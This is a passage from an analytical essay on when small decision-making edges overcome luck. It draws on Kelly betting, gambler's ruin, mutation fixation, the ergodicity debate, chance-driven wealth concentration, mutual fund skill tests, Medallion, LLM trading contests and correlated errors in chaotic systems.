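
Five games are enough in this example, however, because the player starts with a large edge. A player who wins 51% of games wins only about 51.9% of five-game matches. To win 99.8% of matches, she would need to play more than 20,000 games in each.

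Chess can still illustrate how small edges grow if the edge is measured per move. Gwern points out that a slight advantage in choosing each move leads to almost certain victory, because a game contains many moves. The formula does not apply directly, since moves in a game are not independent bets, but the 94% per game may already result from many small differences accumulating.

The essay applies the same averaging argument to human lives. Gwern argues that intelligence matters little to how any particular everyday decision turns out, but it helps consistently, so over a lifetime the noise starts to cancel out and the benefit shows. The argument is plausible for the many small decisions in a career, but weaker for outcomes that depend on a few large ones.

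### An evening at the casino and a year of running one

The casino has a 2.7% edge on even-money bets at a single-zero roulette wheel, so its expected winnings equal one standard deviation at a crossover of about 1,400 bets. A visitor who makes 100 such bets ends with a profit about 36% of the time. A casino that takes a million of them in a year expects to win about 27,000 stakes, with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

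The diffusion claim is right about the visitor's evening. The casino's edge is real, but luck mostly decides the result of 100 bets, and a visitor who wins has not shown any skill. The claim is wrong about the casino's year, although the edge and the noise per bet are the same. Defending it as a general claim about decisions would require showing that the contests that matter end well before the crossover, or that the edge disappears before then. The crossover ranges from about 8 games in basketball to perhaps 24,000 hands for Pluribus.

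Speed can also matter as much as skill. Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand when playing against copies of itself, roughly half the time professionals usually take. At that pace it could play 24,000 hands in less than six days without a break. A professional with the same edge would need about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

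## Edges that multiply, and the risk of ruin

So far the bettor has staked the same amount on every bet, so her wins and losses are added together. Firms, investors and populations usually reinvest what they gain, and each result then multiplies everything they have. An investor who gains 50% and then loses 40% has 90% of her original money (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), although her average return was +5% per period.

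*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a game in which a player starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads adds 50% to her money and tails takes away 40%. The average over all possible runs grows by 5% a round and exceeds 13,000 after 100 rounds. But a typical player, who gets 50 heads and 50 tails, has only about 0.5 left. About 14% of players finish with more than they started with, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

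### How noise lowers growth

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the averaging reply applies to the logarithm of wealth rather than to wealth itself. The *growth rate* is the average change in that logarithm per step. For a small return r, ln(1 + r) is about r − r²/2. If returns have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, averaging this expression gives

growth rate ≈ μ − σ²/2

In the coin game, μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.45, so the growth rate is about 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, a loss of roughly 5% a round. Noise makes an edge take longer to show. It also reduces growth when results multiply instead of adding up, and enough noise can turn a favourable game into a losing one.

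The player can avoid this by staking less. If she stakes a quarter of her money each round, heads adds 12.5% and tails takes away 10%. One of each multiplies her money by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so she now gains about 0.6% a round. Cutting the stake to a quarter reduces the mean return to a quarter, but it reduces the loss from noise to a sixteenth.

The table shows what happens to the bettor who is right 51% of the time if she stakes a fixed share of her wealth on each of 10,000 even-money bets. The median and average are multiples of her starting wealth.

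| Share staked | Growth rate per bet | Median result | Average result | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 93% |
| 2% | 0.0002 | 7.4 | 55 | 84% |
| 4% | about 0 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 10% | −0.003 | almost 0 | 480 million | 0.1% |

At 10%, her median wealth after 1,000 bets is about 5% of what she started with, although her average wealth has risen sevenfold.

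### The best stake

Suppose a bet has edge ε and noise σ per unit staked. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of her wealth has a mean return of fε with a standard deviation of fσ, so her growth rate is about

fε − f²σ²/2

This growth rate is highest when f = ε/σ², where it equals ε²/(2σ²). John Kelly worked out this stake in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), and it is now called the *Kelly fraction*. For the 51% bettor it is 2%, which gives a growth rate of 0.02²/2 = 0.0002. Betting twice the Kelly fraction gives no growth, and betting more than that makes her poorer in the long run.

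How fast her wealth grows therefore depends on how well she knows her edge. If she believes she is right 52% of the time when the true figure is 51%, she will stake 4% of her wealth, and it will not grow.

Because the edge enters the formula squared, the wealth of a bettor who is right 50.5% of the time grows only a quarter as fast as that of one who is right 51% of the time. If both make 100,000 bets on separate events and each stakes her own Kelly fraction, the weaker bettor's median wealth rises about 150-fold and the stronger bettor's about 490 million-fold. With flat stakes, they would have won about 1,000 and 2,000 stakes on average. Reinvestment can thus turn a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy into a very large difference in wealth.

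No bookmaker would accept bets on that scale. Kelly notes that when bettors pool their stakes, heavy betting on an underpriced outcome lowers its odds, and he suggests the same probably happens in stock markets. A player's edge therefore tends to shrink as her capital grows, and compounding slows long before her capital becomes impossibly large.

Staking a Kelly fraction also makes the bettor less likely to be ahead. After 10,000 bets she is ahead 84% of the time, compared with 98% for flat stakes, and she needs about 40,000 bets to reach 98%. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation with a much larger edge. Each run had 700 bets, with an expected profit of 14% of the stake and odds from even money to five to one. Players who started with 1,000 and staked the Kelly fraction finished ahead in 870 of 1,000 runs. Their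 median final bankroll was about 17,000, and the lowest was 18.

Players who staked half the Kelly fraction finished ahead in 954 runs, with a median final wealth of about 8,000 and a minimum of 145. But only one of their runs ended above 100,000, compared with 166 at the full Kelly fraction.

Spreading money over independent bets reduces the growth lost to noise without reducing the edge. If the 51% bettor can place 50 independent bets at once, she can stake 2% of her wealth on each. The growth rates add, so she gains about 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01 per round and doubles her money in about 70 rounds, compared with about 3,500 rounds if she places one bet at a time. If she could divide all her wealth among thousands of independent bets at once, she would lose almost no growth to noise and gain nearly the full 2% per round.

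### Information as a limit on growth

Kelly derived his rule by imagining a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games before the bookmaker knows them. The teams are evenly matched and the bookmaker offers even money. If the wire never makes a mistake, the gambler can stake everything and double his money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, he should stake less, and his best growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, is

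1 + q · log₂(q) + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

where q is the share of correct messages. This is also Shannon's measure of how much information the wire carries. For a wire that is right 51% of the time, it comes to about 0.0003 bits per bet, which is the same growth rate of 0.0002 in natural logarithms.

Kelly's result also covers other odds. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. When the bookmaker keeps no cut, information about the outcome raises the gambler's best growth rate by exactly the mutual information between that information and the outcome. If the bookmaker keeps a cut or restricts the bets, the mutual information is only an upper limit on the increase. For example, a tip that is right 51% of the time is worth nothing if a winning stake of 100 earns a profit of only 95.

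This gives an exact limit on how fast a forecaster can compound her wealth. Suppose the fruit grower can bet on frost at fair odds based on the usual 30% chance. With the weak forecast of 35% or 25%, her wealth can grow by at most about 0.6% a night. The limit rises to about 32% with the better forecast of 60% or 0%, and to about 84% with a perfect forecast. A forecast that varied only half as far from 30% as the weak one would allow about a quarter as much growth.

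A forecast beyond the prediction horizon contains no information, so the growth rate from betting on it is zero. Chaos therefore imposes the kind of ceiling that the ceiling claim requires, at least for bets on the state of a chaotic system. But it limits growth per bet, not total growth. At 0.6% a night, the grower would still double her money in about 116 nights.

The limit on growth is relevant only if the bettor can reinvest her winnings. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His weekly results add instead of multiplying, so he should choose the bet with the highest expected profit.

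### Running out of money

A player who always stakes the same fraction of her wealth, but never all of it, never quite reaches zero as long as she can keep making smaller bets. Kelly points out that staking everything each time maximises a gambler's expected wealth but almost certainly bankrupts him. After ten such bets, the 51% bettor's expected wealth is 22% higher than at the start, but she has any money left in only about one case in 840.

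Flat stakes can also lead to ruin, because the player doesn't reduce them as she loses. Suppose the 51% bettor stakes one unit each time and stops only if she runs out. Let x be the chance that she ever falls one unit below her present position. She loses the next bet with probability 0.49. Otherwise she is one unit up and has to fall two units, which happens with probability x². So

x = 0.49 + 0.51x²

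The relevant solution is x = 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96. To lose k units she must fall one unit k times, so for a bettor who is right with probability p, the chance of eventual ruin is

((1 − p)/p)^k

With 10 units of capital, the 51% bettor's chance of ruin is 67%. With 50 units it is 14%, and with 100 units it is 2%.

Most of this danger comes early. With 10 units, her chance of ruin is about 26% within the first 100 bets and 64% by bet 2,500, the crossover for her edge. The averaging reply holds only for the minority of players who survive. For small edges, the chance of ruin is about e^(−2εk/σ²), so a player with half the edge needs twice the capital to be equally safe.

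Some risks of ruin do not depend on capital. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, compared with 80 for the safe one. However, a robot that always takes the direct route will complete only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and can continue.

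### A mutation as a gambler with one unit

A helpful new mutation is in much the same position as a gambler with very little capital. It starts as a single copy, and the animal or plant that carries it may die without offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a rule of thumb named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane: in a large population, the mutation eventually spreads to every member with a probability of about

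2s/ρ²

Here s is the mutation's average advantage in number of offspring, and ρ² is the variance in that number. In the standard model ρ² is about 1, so a mutation with a 1% advantage spreads only about 2% of the time. The ruin formula gives the same answer for a gambler with one unit, an edge of s and a variance of ρ².

*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested the rule with 200,000 simulations of a population of 250,000 for each size of advantage. The simulated probability closely followed 2s for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones.

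Most losses occur while the mutation is rare. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains that the mutation's further spread is nearly predictable once enough individuals carry it. By the ruin formula, a mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 14% chance of disappearing when it has reached 100 copies and about a 2% chance at 200.

Motoo Kimura's formula, which *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses in its simulations, also accounts for population size. For a single new copy in a simple population of N individuals with one set of genes each, the probability of spreading to all of them is

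(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a population of 1,000, a mutation with no effect spreads 0.1% of the time, and one with a 1% advantage spreads about 2% of the time. But a mutation with a 0.01% advantage spreads only 0.11% of the time, hardly more than one with no effect. Chance determines whether it spreads because its advantage is well below 1/N, where N is the population size. In a population of a million, the same 0.01% advantage makes a mutation about 200 times as likely to spread as one with no effect.

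These results support the diffusion claim for an individual newcomer with a small advantage and few resources, which will usually fail, but not for the population as a whole. If the same 1% improvement arises 150 separate times, the chance that at least one copy spreads is about 95%, though luck determines which one.

### Whether growth is the right objective

Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will eventually get ahead, and stay ahead, of anyone who always stakes a different fraction on the same bets. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that everyone should therefore follow the rule. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he argued that being "virtually certain" to end up richer does not make a strategy best, because people may also care about how much they win or lose.

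In the table above, someone who values every extra pound equally should prefer staking 4% to staking 2%, because the average result is about 3,000 times her starting wealth instead of 55 times. A cautious person may prefer 1%. In the standard economic model, the best stake is the Kelly fraction divided by a measure of risk aversion, which is 1 only for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. For everyone else, the best stake does not get any closer to the Kelly fraction as the number of bets grows.

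Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain why in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Over a long period, very unlikely runs of luck determine the choices of most people who maximise expected utility, the average value they place on the possible outcomes. For the bettor who stakes 4%, half of the 3,000-fold average comes from runs with at least 5,300 wins in 10,000 bets. Such runs occur about once in 30,000 attempts, so someone who chooses 4% for the sake of that average is relying on an outcome she will almost certainly never see.

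Eden and colleagues also prove that investors with a common type of utility function would not give up any of their long-run growth rate to learn how often good and bad years will occur. This is compatible with Kelly's result because his gambler receives information about each bet rather than about overall frequencies.

The physicist Ole Peters defends growth as an objective on different grounds. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he argues that economists wrongly assume that an average over possible outcomes describes what happens to one person over time. A process is called *ergodic* if its average over outcomes equals its average over time. The coin game is not ergodic, because average wealth across players grows while almost every individual player eventually loses. Peters concludes that people should maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time. For someone who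 reinvests everything, this leads to the same choices as Kelly's rule.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no such assumption, since it can apply to a single choice that is never repeated. They also give an example in which choosing by growth rate leads to a bad decision. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first is certain to divide her money by 1,000 every round. The second multiplies it by 10 with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise divides it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. The first has the higher average growth rate because the second's rare loss is so extreme, yet almost anyone would choose the second and very probably end up with $10 million.

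The example works because the rare disaster is unlikely to happen in only three rounds. Over 100,000 rounds it would almost certainly happen, and the growth rate would then be a good guide to the result. So the example shows that the growth rate is not a universal rule for decisions, but it is no objection to using the growth rate for long sequences.

Toda (2023) criticizes Peters's approach more harshly in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*. He shows that it recommends the same investment as expected utility theory when the investor's risk aversion is 1, and argues that it has produced few other testable predictions. For example, he doubts that it can determine how much somebody should save and spend in youth, middle age and retirement.

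Supporters can cite *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in which the same people chose between gambles that added or subtracted money and, separately, between gambles that multiplied it. They were more cautious when results multiplied, as people maximising growth would be. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the study, object that participants received the result of only 10 randomly chosen rounds out of 312, and that multiplying gambles are harder to assess, which could have made people more cautious.

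*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses the coin game to illustrate non-ergodic processes, and argues that learning from past data may fail to support predictions about them. But the odds in this game never change, so past tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. The danger is that a player maximises the wrong average. Baumann and colleagues report that AI agents trained by a standard trial-and-error method to maximise their expected return also ended the game with less than they started with, although a player who stakes a quarter of her money can expect to grow richer.

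In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson argued against maximising growth but conceded that, over enough plays, a person who does so will almost certainly end up with more than someone who follows their own taste for risk. A decision-maker with a small edge can therefore lose to a less skilful rival by staking too much, even in a contest long enough for luck to average out.

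## How chance alone produces lasting leaders

Luck can keep one player ahead for most of a game, and when gains are reinvested, it can give a few players nearly everything. This undermines the last step of the argument from chaos, which is that if chance outweighs small advantages, no decision-maker will come to dominate the others. That step assumes that a contest decided by luck stays roughly level, or at least that the lead keeps changing.

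### Long leads in coin tossing

Suppose two players toss a fair coin 10,000 times, and one scores a point for every head and the other for every tail. There is a 41% chance that one of them leads for at least 90% of the game, though most people would expect each player to lead for about half of it.

This follows from the *arcsine law*. In a long fair game, the chance that a particular player leads for no more than a share x of the time is about

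(2/π) · arcsin(√x)

When x is 0.1, this comes to 20.5%. Either player could be the one who rarely leads, so the chance that one of them leads for at most 10% of the game is twice that, or 41%. The chance that each player leads for between 40% and 60% of the game is only 13%, about the same as the chance that one of them leads for at least 99% of it.

A longer game does not split time in the lead more evenly between the players, because the arcsine law describes each player's share of that time, and the distribution of shares is the same for games of any length. The same formula applies to the time of the last tie. In half of all long games, one player leads for the entire second half.

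Leads last because each toss is independent of the ones before it. After 10,000 tosses, one player is typically about 100 points ahead. Each player is still equally likely to win the next point, so nothing pulls the score back towards a tie. The other player has only about a 32% chance of drawing level at any time in the next 10,000 tosses.

In a series of coin tosses, the lead can grow even as the share of heads approaches 50%. The typical lead is ten times as large after a million tosses as after 10,000, although it falls from 1% of the tosses to 0.1%. People probably expect the lead to alternate between heads and tails because they know that the share of heads approaches 50%.

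Long leads also occur in short contests. In an example from *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a score moves up or down at random over ten rounds. One player wins each round that ends with the score above zero, and the other wins each round that ends with it below. The most likely result is that one player wins all ten rounds, which happens about 35% of the time, compared with 6% for a five-all draw.

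However, a lead of 100 points in 10,000 tosses is too small to count as dominance. Luck can give one player most of the resources only if early gains make later gains larger.

### Random growth and the concentration of wealth

Reinvestment lets chance alone produce lasting leaders. In the model of firm growth that Robert Gibrat published in 1931, every firm's size changes each year by a random percentage, and the odds are the same for large and small firms. No firm is better than any other, but the model still produces a few very large firms and many small ones.

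*Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* (Fargione, Lehman and Polasky, 2011) applies the same idea to investors. All investors start with one unit of wealth, have equal skill and reinvest everything. Each investor's return varies randomly from year to year, independently of the others' returns. Over time, the share of wealth owned by the richest fraction of investors approaches 100%, however small that fraction is.

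Since logarithms of wealth add up in the same way as flat-stake winnings, yearly returns with a standard deviation of σ give the investors' logarithms a standard deviation of σ√t after t years. Equal steps in a logarithm multiply wealth by equal factors, so the luckiest investors end up many times richer than the rest. The share owned by the richest 1% is

Φ(σ√t − 2.33)

where Φ is the same function as in the square-root rule. The table uses a σ of 0.3.

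| Years | Share of wealth owned by the richest 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 42% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 150 | 91% |

Fargione and colleagues found the same rise, from about 40% to 90% between years 50 and 150, in simulations with 100,000 investors. They describe 0.3 as the variance of returns, but their results match a standard deviation of 0.3. The average return does not appear in the formula, so wealth concentrates at the same rate in a growing economy as in a shrinking one.

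Noise therefore does not prevent dominance. In this model, more noise makes wealth concentrate faster, and doubling σ cuts the time required to a quarter.

A small edge barely affects who ends up rich. Suppose one investor in a hundred has a growth rate one percentage point higher than everyone else's. After 50 years, her typical wealth is about 65% above an ordinary investor's. But reaching the richest 1% takes about 140 times the ordinary investor's typical wealth, and more than 98% of the people who get there have no edge. If her growth rate were ten points higher instead, she would have about an even chance of joining them.

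### What stops the concentration

When Fargione and colleagues had every estate pass to two heirs, on average every 80 years, wealth concentrated almost as fast as when estates stayed whole. Halving every fortune leaves the ratio between a large one and a small one unchanged. Booms and recessions made no difference because they affected everyone's returns together. Newcomers with average wealth slowed concentration slightly, while newcomers with little wealth sped it up.

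In the simulation, a tax on the largest inheritances did stop the richest people's share of wealth from growing. The tax applied only to the top 0.1%, and the proceeds benefited everyone. The share settled at a higher level when returns were more variable. The tax works because it takes more from fortunes further above the cutoff, which counteracts luck's tendency to widen the gaps between fortunes.

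Diversification also slows concentration. The model assumes each investor puts everything into their own business. If they each moved half their money into one shared fund, the independent part of their returns would be half as variable, and wealth would take roughly four times as long to concentrate. The model also assumes people spend exactly what they earn from work, so nobody can catch up by saving wages.

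These assumptions matter when the result is applied to real economies. Fargione and colleagues report that the richest 1% of Americans owned between 15% and 40% of the country's wealth at different times in the twentieth century, so their share did not simply climb towards 100%. The model fits the distribution of American wealth in 1995 better than Pareto's law, the usual formula for large fortunes. But lasting differences in skill can also produce a few very large fortunes, so the good fit does not show that luck produced the American ones.

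Luck can also produce dominance when success attracts more success. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Adding two balls each time instead of one makes the final share follow the arcsine law, so one colour ends up with at least 90% of the balls in 41% of cases. Early draws matter most because the urn holds few balls at that stage, and later draws tend to preserve the resulting share.

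### Firms that stay on top

Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, argues that even among identical firms, some would often earn high profits for years, a pattern that looks like evidence of better managers or resources. In one of his models, firms start alike and their costs then drift up or down at random. Firms with lower costs earn more, and a firm that gets ahead tends to stay ahead for the same reason as the player in the coin game.

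The leading firm in this model has lower costs, which give it a real edge over its rivals while they last, but it acquired that edge by luck. Its profits are therefore poor evidence that its managers make better decisions.

Researchers who want to separate luck from skill need to know how many firms would stay on top by chance. If 10,000 firms each had a 50% chance of finishing in the top half every year, regardless of the year before, about 10 would finish there ten years in a row. But if a firm in the top half had an 80% chance of staying there the next year, about 670 would finish there all ten years, even though no firm had better long-run prospects than another.

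In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) made a more detailed comparison of this kind for American companies from 1965 to 2008. They ranked firms by return on assets and by Tobin's q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. They modeled chance as a Markov chain, in which a firm's prospects for next year depend only on its present rank. *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*, a related analysis in Ivey Business Journal, used just over 220,000 yearly results from firms on American exchanges.

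Henderson and colleagues found more firms with sustained high performance than the model would produce by chance, but also that chance would produce enough such firms to fool many observers. The test probably understates skill, because the model's probabilities of keeping a high rank come from real firms. Some of those firms may keep their rank because they are better, and the model would then treat part of their skill as chance.

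Even the excess over chance may not come from higher average performance. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* reports that Henderson and colleagues also proposed a random model in which firms differ only in how often their resources change, and that this model fits the data well. In this model, a firm whose resources seldom change keeps a lucky position longer.

Long periods of leadership are rare among firms. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, studied 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Only a very small minority achieved superior performance, and it very rarely lasted long. This does not contradict the coin game, because staying near the top of a large industry is much harder than being ahead of one rival, and competitors can copy whatever put a firm there.

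### Luck and skill among mutual funds

Mutual funds provide better data on skill because they report monthly returns, which researchers can compare with simple benchmarks. A fund's *alpha* is its average return minus that of a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market. Before costs, the alphas of all active investors must average zero, since one investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss.

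Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, examined 3,156 actively managed American funds from January 1984 to September 2006. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, leaving funds with the same ups and downs but no skill. They then drew 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every fund's alpha. They did this 10,000 times to see how good the best records would look through luck alone.

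The table shows each fund's alpha divided by its standard error, which is the typical error that luck causes in the estimate. A figure above 2 would normally count as good evidence of skill for a single fund chosen in advance.

| Position among the funds | Luck alone | Actual, after costs | Actual, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
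| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

If no manager had any skill, the best 1% of the funds, about 32, would still have scored above 2.45. After costs, the best 1% of real funds did almost exactly as well. Before costs they scored above 3.03, and only about 3% of the simulations produced a figure that high, so some managers seem to have had skill, but most of their gains went to costs. The weak funds did worse than bad luck could easily explain, even before costs.

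Fama and French estimate that true alphas before costs have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. By this estimate, fewer than 16% of managers have an edge greater than 1.25 points, and about 2.3% have one greater than 2.5. If luck typically moves a fund's yearly result by 5 points, a manager with an edge of 1.25 points needs 16 years for the accumulated edge to equal the typical accumulated effect of luck. The funds in the sample had records of about nine years on average, too short to identify most managers of that quality.

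Fama and French's test may also have missed some skilled managers. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried it on simulated data in which they had made some funds outperform, and it had little power to detect them. The problem came from funds with short histories. A simulation might include only 11 of a fund's 23 months of returns, and so few months can produce a very high score by luck, which set the standard for real funds too high. An earlier method by Kosowski and colleagues often found skill where there was none. When Harvey and Liu corrected Fama and French's method, the evidence for skill fell between the two earlier results.

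Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, allowed for luck in another way and concluded that 75% of funds had an alpha of zero after costs. They found that a significant proportion of funds were skilled before 1996, but almost none by 2006. An edge that disappears within a decade may not last until its crossover.

### The Medallion fund

The strongest known counterexample is Medallion, a private fund run by the trading firm Renaissance Technologies. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman reports that Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. It had no losing year before fees.

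Chance could produce a record like Medallion's 31 years without a loss. If 10,000 funds each had a 75% chance of making money in any year, about one of them would do so 31 years in a row. The size of Medallion's returns is much harder to attribute to luck. Zuckerman's yearly figures have a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, so luck would typically move a 31-year average by about 6 points. Medallion's average is about nine standard errors above even a benchmark of 15% a year, which is too far for the luckiest of 10,000 unskilled funds to reach.

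Medallion's edge on each trade may nevertheless be small. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, as saying it was right on 50.75% of its trades. If the trades were independent even-money bets, the crossover would come at about 4,400 trades, which a computerised fund can make very quickly. But Mercer's figure comes from a remark, and nobody outside the firm can check it.

The yearly returns are also uncertain, because Renaissance does not publish audited results for Medallion. In 2021 people connected with the firm agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle a dispute over tax on the fund's profits. The settlement is independent evidence that the profits were enormous, but it does not show the percentage earned in any year.

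Medallion also shows that a large, lasting edge need not lead to dominance. At 66% a year, $100 would have grown to hundreds of millions of dollars over the 31 years, but Renaissance limits the fund's size and pays out profits, so investors could not leave their gains in the fund to compound.

### Language models as traders

Companies and researchers have begun to let language models trade in live markets. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 held a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, DeepSeek V3.1 gained about 5%, and the other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60%.

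The contest was far too short to show which model was best. Suppose one model was skilled enough to beat its benchmark in 84% of years, an excellent record for a fund manager. By the square-root rule, it would be ahead after 17 days only about 59% of the time, and it would need about four years to have a 98% chance of being ahead. The models could also borrow to enlarge their bets, so a heavy loss might come from staking too much rather than from poor forecasts.

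*LiveTradeBench*, by Yu, Li and You (2025), tested 21 models on live market data for 50 days. The same skilled trader would have about a 65% chance of being ahead after 50 days. With 21 models, the winner is likely to look skilled even if none of them is. If their results were independent, the best of 21 models with no edge would finish about 1.9 standard deviations above the group's average, whereas the trader's skill would add only about 0.4 over the same period. A convincing trial would have to run for years, or researchers could test whether the winner of one trial also wins the next.

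## When decisions share their errors or are few

The averaging reply holds only when there are many decisions and their errors are independent. Even a slight correlation between the errors can limit how much averaging helps, no matter how many decisions there are.

In the derivation of the square-root rule, the product of two independent errors, e₁e₂, averaged zero. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the product averages ρσ² instead. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n decisions, and each pair adds 2ρσ² to the average squared error of the total. Adding nσ² for the decisions themselves and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average result:

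σ² · [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The first part shrinks as n grows, but the second stays the same. For independent decisions the variance would be σ²/n, so n correlated decisions average out noise only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the *effective number of decisions*, and it never exceeds 1/ρ.

The table applies the formula to the bettor who is right 51% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | 1,000 bets count as | Chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets | Highest chance, however many bets |
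|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 67% | 74% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 58% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 54% | 54% |

To have an 84% chance of being ahead, she needs an effective number of decisions of 2,500. She can never reach that number if the correlation is above 0.0004. Players with a larger edge can succeed despite more correlation. At a correlation of 0.05, a player who is right 70% of the time can still reach a 97% chance of being ahead.

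Correlation between errors matters less when a rival suffers the same errors. A recession hurts two lenders in the same economy, but comparing their profits removes most of its effect. Only luck that they do not share hides the difference in their judgement.

Shared luck also matters less when it changes often. Suppose a lender with the 51% bettor's ratio of edge to noise makes 1,000 loans a year, and the state of the economy causes a correlation of 0.05 between results in the same year. If each year's luck is unrelated to the next's, each year adds about 20 to her effective number, and she reaches the crossover after about 127 years. If the shared luck changed every week instead, and she made 20 loans a week for 50 weeks a year, she would reach it in just under five years.

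### How chaos can make outcomes independent

In many chaotic systems, small differences grow quickly, which makes forecasts fail and luck change quickly. *Memory loss for time-dependent dynamical systems* (Ott, Stenlund and Young, 2012) compares two sets of runs whose starting states follow different probability distributions. The system loses its memory if the two distributions converge. In strongly chaotic systems the difference between them shrinks exponentially, so the distant past soon has almost no effect on the odds.

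The logistic map with α at 4 is an extreme case. Each value determines the next, yet values at any two different steps have a correlation of exactly zero. The average over 1,000 steps is typically within about 0.011 of 0.5, as it would be for 1,000 independent draws from the same distribution.

The standard physical example is a dispersing billiard, in which a ball bounces without friction among rounded obstacles, much like the disks in Heninger's pinball calculation. In *A note on the finite-dimensional distributions of dispersing billiard processes*, Leppänen and Stenlund (2017) consider measurements that vary smoothly with the ball's position and direction. The correlation between measurements k bounces apart shrinks at least as fast as θ^k, where θ is a constant below 1. This is fast enough for the central limit theorem, the result behind the square-root rule, to apply, so the total of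 n measurements follows a bell curve whose width grows as √n. The total's variance per bounce is the variance of one measurement plus twice the sum of that measurement's covariances with all later ones.

If correlation fades, so that each result has a correlation of r with the next, r² with the one after and so on, the same sum shows that n decisions count as about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, that is a third of n. The fruit grower with the weak forecast would then need about 450 nights to reach her crossover instead of 150, or fifteen years instead of five. But the effective number of decisions keeps growing with n, whereas it can't exceed 1/ρ when every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ.

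In some chaotic systems, correlations fade slowly. *Limit theorems in the stadium billiard* (Bálint and Gouëzel, 2018) studies a ball moving on a table with two straight sides joined by semicircles. The motion is chaotic, but the ball can bounce back and forth between the straight sides for a long time, so for most measurements the scatter of the total over n bounces grows as √(n log n) instead of √n. After a million bounces, the extra factor is about 3.7. An advantage that grows in proportion to n still outgrows this scatter, but it takes longer.

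Fast memory loss therefore weakens the argument from chaos. Although it supports premise 1, because forecasts of the exact state soon fail, it undermines premise 4, because the luck in decisions that are far apart becomes independent and averages out.

This can remain true when the rules change. Ott and colleagues proved that some simple chaotic maps lose their memory exponentially fast even if a different rule applies at every step. For maps with sudden jumps, their proof required the rule to change slowly. *Dispersing billiards with moving scatterers* (2012) extends the result to billiards whose obstacles shift slightly between bounces. However, the odds can drift even as the system loses its memory. A decision-maker who still relies on the old odds then misjudges every later decision, which can destroy her edge even if the luck in those decisions stays independent.

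Averaging works less well in a system with several stable regimes. *Transitions across Melancholia States in a Climate Model* (2018) examines a simplified climate that can be either warm or frozen over. *Robustness of competing climatic states* (2021) explains that, without outside disturbances, the starting state determines which regime such a climate stays in. Random disturbances can push it from one regime to another.

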